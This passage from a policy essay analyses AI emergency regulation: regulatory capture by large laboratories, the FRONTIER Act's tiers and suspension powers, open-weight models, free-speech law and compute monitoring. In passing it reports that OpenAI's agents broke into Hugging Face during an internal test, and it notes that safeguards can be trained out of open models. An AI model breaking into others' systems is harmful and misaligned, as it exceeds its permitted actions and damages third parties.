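A large AI company could easily afford a suspension or a yearly audit that might ruin a small one. If the economists who worry about entrenchment are right, an emergency law could give the large companies it restrains more protection from their rivals.

### How a rule can help a company that has to obey it

In the classic account, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over the entry of new rivals is one of the things they most want from the state. They often succeed because each company in a small industry has a lot at stake, while the costs fall on millions of people who each lose too little to protest. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways, which were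 losing freight to trucks, wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads.

"Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, offers one reason a company might ask for a rule that binds it too. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, because the rivals then have to charge higher prices or leave the market.

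Emergency rules for AI, and the standing rules that usually come with them, could protect the largest companies in three ways. An audit is expensive whatever the company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Officials who know little about frontier models have to rely on the leading laboratories for expertise, which lets the laboratories shape the rules. And an official who can suspend a single model can use that power against a competitor of a company they favour. Exempting small companies would reduce the burden of fixed costs, but it would not prevent this favouritism.

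Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 40 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 million, and 0.4 percent for a company with $5 billion. If the small company closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large company gains $50 million in annual sales. At a profit margin of 50 percent, those sales add $25 million in profit, which is $5 million more than the large company spends on compliance.

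That would hardly justify a lobbying campaign. The large company would gain much more from getting rid of a rival that might have grown. If the small company had a one-in-ten chance of someday taking $1 billion a year in sales from the large one, its disappearance would add another $50 million a year to the large company's expected profit.

Whether a bill entrenches the leading AI companies depends on how it affects companies that could plausibly challenge them. A ten-person company that builds a scheduling app on a leading laboratory's model is a customer of that laboratory, so exempting the company does little for competition among developers.

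### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
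| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register and pay fees |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the safety framework is good enough |

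Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends these tiers as proportionate. He compares the yearly audit to a professor's quick check that a student has answered the question, and the licensed assessment to the slow work of judging the argument. Only the largest developers would need the licensed assessment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so the top tier is unlikely to be much bigger.

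Because the thresholds cover 36 months, a company just inside the "large" tier might earn only about $17 million a year, and the hypothetical $20 million compliance cost would be 120 percent of its revenue. But it would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, mostly with investors' money, and $20 million is 6 percent of that. A company just inside the top tier would pay 0.6 percent of its spending. The smaller company's burden is thus a hundred times heavier as a share of revenue but only ten times heavier as a share of spending, which is probably the better measure of what a well-funded newcomer can afford.

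Even that difference would disappear if the top tier's extra duties made compliance ten times as expensive for the largest developers. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan does not estimate either cost or specify how the government would divide registration fees among companies. A flat fee would be the greatest burden for the smallest company that has to register.

Chips and engineers cost far more than audits. A newcomer does not need a yearly audit until it has spent $1 billion, and very few companies can raise that much. The audit might discourage a few investors, but it would not be the main barrier for most challengers.

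A company reaches the top tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending tests, so a research company that had spent well over $10 billion but sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test. This change should not worry people concerned about entrenchment, because a company that can spend $10 billion can pay an assessor.

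His other proposal is riskier for newcomers. The Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. King wants to allow both, because better methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation. He is right about the danger, but a lower threshold would also cover smaller companies, so the largest developers would have a reason to lobby for it.

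This dispute has already begun over another bill. In October 2026 David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, attacked a draft that he said Anthropic had written. The draft would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

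Sacks has a good argument against any fixed threshold. If computation became half as expensive every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and companies that nobody now considers frontier developers would exceed the threshold. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years. But an official who wanted to please the largest developers could decide each time that no increase was warranted.

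The bill's definitions might also treat a startup as a frontier developer if it cheaply adapts another company's frontier model, even though it did almost none of the computation. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the computation that counts towards the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. A court might well decide that the startup had not "trained" the model in the relevant sense. Congress could remove the doubt by counting only the computation that each company pays for.

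Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. That is a fair description of the licensed assessments and roughly true of the audits, but it is not true of the emergency power.

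### Orders against a single company

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model from any frontier developer, even one with no revenue. A company just inside the "large" tier would spend about $41 million on AI during a 45-day provisional order, and about $123 million if the suspension lasted 135 days. If it had only one model, it would have nothing to sell in the meantime, while a larger company could still sell its other products. The maximum penalty is $10 million a day regardless of a company's size, so two days of penalties could exceed the smaller company's yearly revenue.

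Exempting small developers from the power would be a mistake, because a developer's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous. It would be better to protect them by shortening provisional orders, or by compensating developers if a court later overturns their suspensions.

Partial restrictions make milder orders possible, but they also allow favouritism. A Secretary could bar one company from selling its model to banks while letting a rival sell them an equally risky one. The bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to treat similar models alike, although a judge might find an unexplained difference in treatment arbitrary. Congress could require the Secretary to explain in each final order why comparable models may stay on sale.

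Rivals might also trigger the process. The bill would create a confidential channel for any frontier developer or member of the public to report a serious incident. A competitor would have the skill to find a flaw and a reason to exaggerate it. The report that preceded the order against Claude Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, which sells its own AI models.

Officials should still accept such reports, because few people outside AI companies can test a frontier model properly. At its hearing, the suspended developer would see the evidence and could expose a weak accusation. It is less clear whether the developer would learn who made the accusation, since the Under Secretary must limit access to incident reports. The Secretary should at least find out whether the person reporting a flaw profits from the suspension, and should have the government's own testers reproduce the flaw before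 making an order final.

### Officials who depend on the laboratories

AI companies' influence over the tests may matter more than their influence over the bill. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, work out how to measure whether AI systems are starting to improve themselves. The center would work with frontier developers and others, using measurements that the developers supply.

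Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." If the benchmark suits the leading laboratories' way of building models, a newcomer that works differently may fail it, or spend a year proving by other means that its model is safe.

The government could hire its own experts, but nearly everyone qualified to test a frontier model has worked at a frontier laboratory, and many of them will want to go back. Khan suggests that officials withdraw from decisions about their former employers and wait before returning to the industry. Khan would also let the public body write the final version of every test and publish its methods.

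Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer chooses and pays its own assessor from a list of licensed organisations. King thinks competition will improve assessors' work, because no developer wants an assessor that is slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer one that is lenient. To prevent this, the bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary could take away the licence of one that did shoddy work. Congress's auditors would also report every year on the assessors' independence.

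Khan suggests a simpler approach, in which the government does the assessments itself. Private assessors are useful when officials have too many products to examine, but there are only five or so developers. Government assessment would avoid the conflict of interest, but it needs a capable public office, and the bill provides no money for one. An article on the forum LessWrong criticizing the bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An Under Secretary with few staff would have to rely on the laboratories' experts, even when deciding whether a model was an emergency.

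The end of the Fable controls shows how access to officials can help a large company. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI ended within weeks through informal negotiations. A startup could not have matched the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised, and might have had nobody in Washington to negotiate for it.

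### What the companies asked for

The largest AI companies asked for different rules in June 2026, though one would expect similar requests if they wanted emergency rules in order to crush their rivals. OpenAI's blueprint would require the government to test the most capable models before release but give officials no power to block a release. If officials missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Eight days later, Khan reports, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

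OpenAI also wanted a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. It said that the rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law", though Khan notes that it did not specify who would pay for compliance or where the threshold would be. Its proposal to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation could matter more to competitors. A newcomer waiting for an evaluation could then sell its model to the public but not to the government. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI preferred the civilian testing center, with which it already worked, to the National Security Agency, which the White House had put in charge.

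By the autumn the companies sounded much more alike. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. They had also been privately discussing a joint safety body, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026). An agreement among rivals to produce less would normally alarm a competition authority, because cartels raise prices this way. The companies' reason is safety, but a regulator approving such an agreement would want to check that it covered only safety and that newcomers could join on the same terms.

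On 30 November several leaders of AI companies again called for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted the government to be able to halt a model that had become too powerful to contain. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they also wanted common standards so that a company that takes time over safety does not lose out to a faster one.

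Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was obvious regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would control the regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that big laboratories can absorb these fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. This objection is sound against a law that covers every model, but it does not apply to a law whose threshold is 10^26 operations, unless that law counts adapted models in the way described above.

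Sacks had made the charge before, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would work under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In August 2026 Sacks attacked the plan as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A queue would delay large companies too, but a startup with six months of cash left would find it harder to wait.

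Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups have their own interest in light rules, as do some large companies. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. A month later Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to its own committee. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies spent less on direct lobbying, at least early on. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on it in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

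These are early commitments and may differ from what each side finally spent on the 2026 elections. But they are some evidence against the idea that the largest AI companies are united in buying regulation, because most of the money came from people who wanted less regulation. Brockman helped fund that side before he signed the November essay.

Some free-market critics object to any close partnership between the government and AI companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field* calls such partnerships "cartelization" and doubts that startups will be invited to join. It criticizes other federal plans, including a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and proposes that the federal government largely stop regulating AI. That would prevent officials from using regulation to protect the leading companies, but it would not reduce the advantages those companies already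 have in chips, data and money.

For the main academic study of industry influence, "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts mostly feared a different danger, that the industry would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues reach the agenda, thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academics. These interviews record what experts believe and don't measure how much influence companies have. Still, OpenAI's June blueprint, whose tests cannot stop a release, fits the experts' worry better than it fits Sacks's.

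### Whether self-interest discredits the warning

Supporters of emergency powers point out that the strongest US order so far was against Anthropic, a leading laboratory, which shows that officials do not simply serve the largest companies. But emergency powers could still harm competition, because an order against one leading company can help the others. Anthropic also recovered quickly, going public five months after the order in the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A young company that lost its only product for eighteen days might have had more trouble attracting investors.

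They can also reply that a company may profit from a warning that is true. A firm that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fire, but the danger of fire is real. Amodei's stake in regulation is a good reason to check what he says against evidence from people who don't work for him. It doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and the records of the July attack on Hugging Face are much better evidence about that.

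Sacks questions the companies' motives by asking why, if they think AI is moving too fast, they need Washington's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) takes this to show that they are insincere. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, so it can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still hesitate to go first.

Some of the largest AI companies have slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused training of most of its capable models in September and said the pause had hurt it competitively. Anthropic put off early training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies had other reasons for delay, such as OpenAI's security failures, and a public company has to think about its reputation. Even so, a company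 that only wanted to burden its rivals would not slow its own training first.

The details of a proposal are a better guide to its effect on competition. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A uniform wait would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. In its own experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days, but only after training a model that advances the frontier. A similar law would mostly bind whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. It would be hard to accuse Amodei and Altman of entrenchment if they supported a 60- to 90-day wait that applied only after a company advanced the frontier.

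## Open-weight models and the freedom to publish

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline within hours in June 2026 because customers used it over the internet and never had a copy. Nobody could carry out the same order against an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

A government that wants to be able to stop every dangerous model must therefore act on open-weight models before their release. Open-source advocates object to this step most, because it turns a power to switch off a product into a power to forbid publication.

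### After the weights are out

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people can get open-weight models, and anyone can modify them or run them on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw them and usually can't see what people do with them.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, studied the problem for President Biden. Its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, explains that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training and then share the altered version. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

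An order issued after a release would still have some effect. Large and popular models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA points out, so a government could tell cloud companies to stop running one and tell Hugging Face to stop distributing it. That would cut off most ordinary users, but it would do much less to stop a criminal with his own hardware or someone using a copy on a server in another country.

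A law can also rule out open weights without explicitly banning them. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have required officials to weigh the benefits of open-source systems against the difficulty of removing a dangerous one from the market. But officials would also have scored each application on the developer's plans to trace the system, prevent risky modifications, monitor it and shut it down if necessary. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, worked out that an open-weight model would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment. He thought this was the right result for any model dangerous enough to need a permit. He also saw no room for compromise, because open-source advocates regard the freedom to do anything with a model as the whole point of releasing it.

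### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the best-known early statement of the advocates' case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models.

Howard points out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. If the law demands such a guarantee for an AI model, a company can provide it only by keeping the model to itself and selling access to a restricted service, while its own staff keep full access. He thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers predict, the few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. Everyone who craves power would then try to join them, bribe them or steal the weights.

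Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. People would be liable for harm they did with a model, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass a safety check. Governments could also secure the chemical laboratories and DNA printers that an attacker would need.

Unlike most objections to emergency powers, this one gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous. Howard accepts that if progress levels off, licensing would be a shame but tolerable. He and supporters of emergency powers therefore worry about the same future, but disagree about what would happen in it if everyone had a powerful model. Howard expects defenders to win because most people are not malicious. That seems more plausible for software, where one programmer can write a fix that protects millions of computers, than for biology, where a single attacker might release a pathogen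 months before anyone had a vaccine.

Parts of the essay are less convincing now. Howard wrote that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. Howard could reply that OpenAI was using the models when it gave them tools and a task, but then rules about use would have to cover much of what laboratories do during development. He also argued that there was plenty of time, but the estimate he cited, a less than 1 percent chance of transformative artificial general intelligence arriving by 2043, now looks far too confident.

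In a follow-up, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguished releasing a model, which means publishing its weights, from deploying it, which means running it as a service or inside a product. The largest American companies mostly deployed their models, so a law aimed only at releases would have spared them. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict deployment and even internal use. But its milder measures, such as blocking certain users or requiring safeguards, work only if the developer controls every running copy. An open-weight developer would probably have to choose between publishing the weights and withholding them.

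Howard's views on licensing are more definite than those of the wider movement. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has more than 1,800 signatories, including leaders of AI companies, such as Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and scholars of present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. They concede that people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also acknowledge that they differ on how developers should release open-source AI, so the statement does not commit them to opposing every restriction. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

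The July attack gave open-source advocates a new argument, because limits on the best American models had kept Hugging Face from using them to defend itself. The episode fits Howard's warning that restrictions would leave the rest of society unable to protect itself. However, Hugging Face employs some of the world's most skilled AI engineers, and a small hospital with the same access might not know how to use it.

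### Marginal risk

Much of this argument depends on what people compare an open model with. Kapoor and colleagues propose comparing it with closed models and older technology, such as web search. They define marginal risk as the extra risk from deliberate misuse that the open model creates.

Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, 130 with closed models, and 140 if a certain open model were also available. The open model's marginal risk is ten attacks a year. Blaming it for all 40 of the attacks that AI made possible would greatly overstate the case for restricting it.

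Kapoor and his co-authors set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises. To see how they work, imagine that a developer wants to publish a model about as good at hacking as the one that attacked Hugging Face:

1. The analyst specifies the threat. Here, a criminal gang uses the model to break into hospitals' computers and demand a ransom.
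2. The analyst considers the risk without the release. Gangs already attack hospitals, and some could trick a closed model into helping.
3. Next come the existing defences. Hospitals can install repairs and keep backups, and the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close a gang's account.
4. The analyst then looks for evidence of extra risk. The July attack is some evidence, although OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. A gang could strip such safeguards from an open model, so the attack is a better guide to an open release than to the product OpenAI sells.
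5. The analyst asks how hard it would be to defend against the extra risk. Hospitals could use the same model to find their own security holes, but one with three computer technicians might take months to fix them.
6. Finally, the analyst states what remains uncertain. OpenAI's agents had almost unlimited computing power, which a gang would not, and another developer might soon publish a model just as capable.

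On this evidence, publishing the model would probably add a real risk, mostly in the first months. That would justify delaying the release while hospitals repaired their systems, but hardly a permanent ban.

In 2024 Kapoor and his co-authors applied the same framework and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They judged that automated AI searches for security holes added little risk, since society had coped with earlier tools of this kind, though they expected such judgments to change as models and defences improved. For most other kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, they found that existing studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk.

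The test can miss harm that builds up over many releases, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add five attacks a year to a baseline of 100, no single release looks alarming, but the total rises to 150 attacks a year. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the situation in a fixed year as well as with the models already available.

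### How much warning closed models give

NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of imposing restrictions later. This was a reasonable position, though NTIA recognized that proof of a dangerous capability might come only after somebody had released a model that had it.

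If the most capable models are closed, officials can get that proof early by observing the models' effects before open models catch up. How much warning they get depends on how far open models lag behind, which is why NTIA wanted the government to measure the gap.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year and a half, in a comment cited in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. By 10 February 2025, *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) described R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as on a par with o1, which puts the lag in that case at less than five months.

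One pair of models does not establish a trend, and a model that matches another at reasoning may still be worse at hacking. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think the lag between closed models and their open equivalents is a matter of months. If the lag were five months, a FRONTIER Act order that ran for its full first term of about four and a half months would use up nearly all of it, whereas a lag of eighteen months would let officials study a closed model for a year and still act before an open equivalent appeared.

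A short lag weakens both sides of the argument. It gives officials less time to gather evidence, so waiting is riskier. But it also means that blocking a particular release achieves less, because someone else will soon publish a comparable model, perhaps in a country where the order has no force.

### Code as speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute used a single sentence to call the 2024 model bill a system of prior restraint. The full argument would be that publishing a model is speech, that a permit requirement or shutdown order stops this speech in advance, and that the First Amendment almost never allows the government to do that.

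Courts have not settled whether publishing a model is speech. American courts came closest in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish and discuss it with other researchers. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but did not extend protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. The Supreme Court never heard the case, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

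Later judges considered what a program does as well as what it expresses. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the code's function matters when courts weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a different appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Trial courts have since allowed restrictions on files for 3D-printing guns.

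Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They want the government to restrict dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think the weights are probably unprotected, because there may be trillions of them, nobody discusses them individually, and they instruct a machine much as object code does.

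This is probably right, but not obviously so. A digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment surely protects it. One difference is that a musician chose what the recording would express, and nobody made that choice for each weight. Still, as Kapoor and his co-authors note, scientists need the weights for several kinds of safety research, so publishing them does communicate something to other scientists. Mark and Scher also expect courts to treat text that people write with a model's help as those people's own protected speech. A judge might therefore ask whether an order that took away a popular writing tool burdened its users' speech, even if the weights were not speech.

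### Secret research

The First Amendment problem is much more serious if the government tries to keep AI research secret. Someone who can read a paper on a better training method may not need anyone else's weights, so a government that blocked the release of a dangerous model might also want to classify the research behind it.

Secrecy rules for AI would be modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law and its successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even a professor with no government funding. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a similar rule for AI would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government directly forbids a publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional.

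The government cannot stop a newspaper from printing a document just by classifying it. In 1971 it asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. The test usually taken from the case, in Justice Potter Stewart's words, is whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher doubted that a fear about future AI could meet this standard, because AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as the atomic bomb had. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the government somewhat better evidence about hacking, but it still falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

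Secrecy can matter a great deal, as physicists showed before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard and his colleagues acted voluntarily, and a voluntary agreement among AI researchers would not raise the same constitutional problem as required secrecy. A government could encourage such an agreement without emergency powers.

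Export law might also apply to the same research, since an official can describe publication as export. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China. According to Gupta and Reddie, a researcher who posted code online would have exported it under the bill if a covered Chinese organisation downloaded it. The bill defined AI so broadly that it covered practically all software. It would also have overridden NSDD-189, a presidential directive that exempts fundamental research from such controls.

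Gupta and Reddie add that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, and that the software American companies use to build their models includes Chinese contributions. They expected the bill to need heavy changes before it could pass. The bill is still a useful warning, because a scientist who cannot tell whether a web page counts as an export may decide not to publish.

### Permission to publish

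Courts are more lenient towards licensing than towards outright bans. Mark and Scher think judges would treat a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing weights as an administrative prior restraint, the category that includes film censorship and parade permits. The government can impose such a restraint if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, provides access to a court, and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. It may not need these safeguards if the rule applies regardless of what the speech says and regulates only its time, place or manner.

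An AI rule that ignored content altogether would be hard to write. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, for example, requires looking at what its text says. If a court considered the rule content-based, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher find this standard demanding but possible to meet.

Mark and Scher rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from training two designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher compare such training to an open release that helps dangerous people. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the charity wanted to work directly with the groups, and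 the Court stressed that its members could still say whatever they liked independently. Someone who publishes weights publicly is closer to an independent speaker.

The FRONTIER Act was written mainly for companies' products, and it would fall short on two of the four safeguards if a court treated weights as speech. A developer forbidden to publish could not ask a judge to review the facts while a provisional order was in force, and would later carry the burden of proof in court. Congress could fix both problems by requiring the Secretary to go before a judge within, say, two weeks of any order that stops a publication. The release would stay blocked until then, so the public would lose little protection.

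### Acting before it is too late

Supporters of emergency powers have a strong reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are published. If officials mistakenly hold up a harmless model for two months, the developer can still publish it afterward.

Officials can wait for better evidence about a hosted model and still prevent most of the harm that lies ahead, because they can have it switched off at any time. An order issued after an open-weight model is released prevents very little, so officials have to decide earlier, on weaker evidence, and will more often be wrong. Those mistakes would hurt open-source developers, which seems a fair reason to give them a faster hearing than companies that host their models.

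But if irreversibility alone could justify an order blocking a model's release, officials could renew the order indefinitely, because a release would be just as irreversible on the ninetieth day as on the first. The limit should be marginal risk, so the order should stand only while publishing the model would add substantially to what attackers can already get.

In 1979 a federal judge blocked a publication for fear of catastrophe. The magazine *The Progressive* had planned an article claiming to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and the judge reasoned that information with enough destructive potential could endanger "the right of life itself". No higher court decided whether he was right, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information.

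## Monitoring of computing power and research

To block an open-weight model before its release, an official has to know that somebody is training it. The same is true of a model that a company uses only internally, because no customers will be there to report problems with it. Critics conclude that a government can't have a working emergency power over AI unless it monitors AI developers constantly. If they are right, that monitoring does some harm even if no official ever uses the power.

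### What an official needs to know

That conclusion is a little too strong. The commerce secretary ordered Claude Fable 5 offline after Amazon researchers found a flaw in its safeguards, and he learned of the flaw without a surveillance system. Employees, rivals and victims can also report problems. Enforcement of the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies only after an incident, could usually rely on such reports.

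The earlier an emergency power lets officials act, the more they have to know about ordinary work in which nothing has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model that has harmed nobody yet, perhaps one still in training. Outsiders can't report such a model, and its developer may prefer not to.

Most proposals for getting this information begin with compute monitoring, which means tracking who owns, rents or uses the chips that train and run large AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a long training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a developer would need 30,000 H100s for a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, and a project of that size is hard to hide.

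The simplest kind of monitoring is a register, in which developers report their largest training runs to the government. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required such reports for runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. A register might record the developer's name, the amount of computation and the results of safety tests. But it depends on developers' honesty, so governments have also sought information from other people.

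### Asking the cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. They would also have to report any foreigners they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, pointed out that other industries already made similar checks.

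The civil-liberties objection is that a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so the rule would make it much harder for anyone to rent a server anonymously. It would also reach well beyond AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the "expansive" definition of cloud services included proxy services, content delivery networks and domain name services. A dissident who hides behind a proxy has good reason to want anonymity and lacks the means to train a frontier model. If the government only wanted to find large training runs, it could limit the checks to customers who rent, say, a thousand advanced chips or more.

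Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to Biden's AI order and to a 2021 order on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity. That emergency dates from 2015, so the proposal is a small piece of evidence for the ratchet effect. But the Commerce Department was slow to finish it. An entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still described it as a proposal in March 2025.

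The department returned to the subject in November 2026 with a rule that did take effect. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based, or with parent companies based, in China, Russia or about twenty other places. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The licence requirement also covers data centres where someone trains models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre may therefore have to find out what models its customers are training and for whom.

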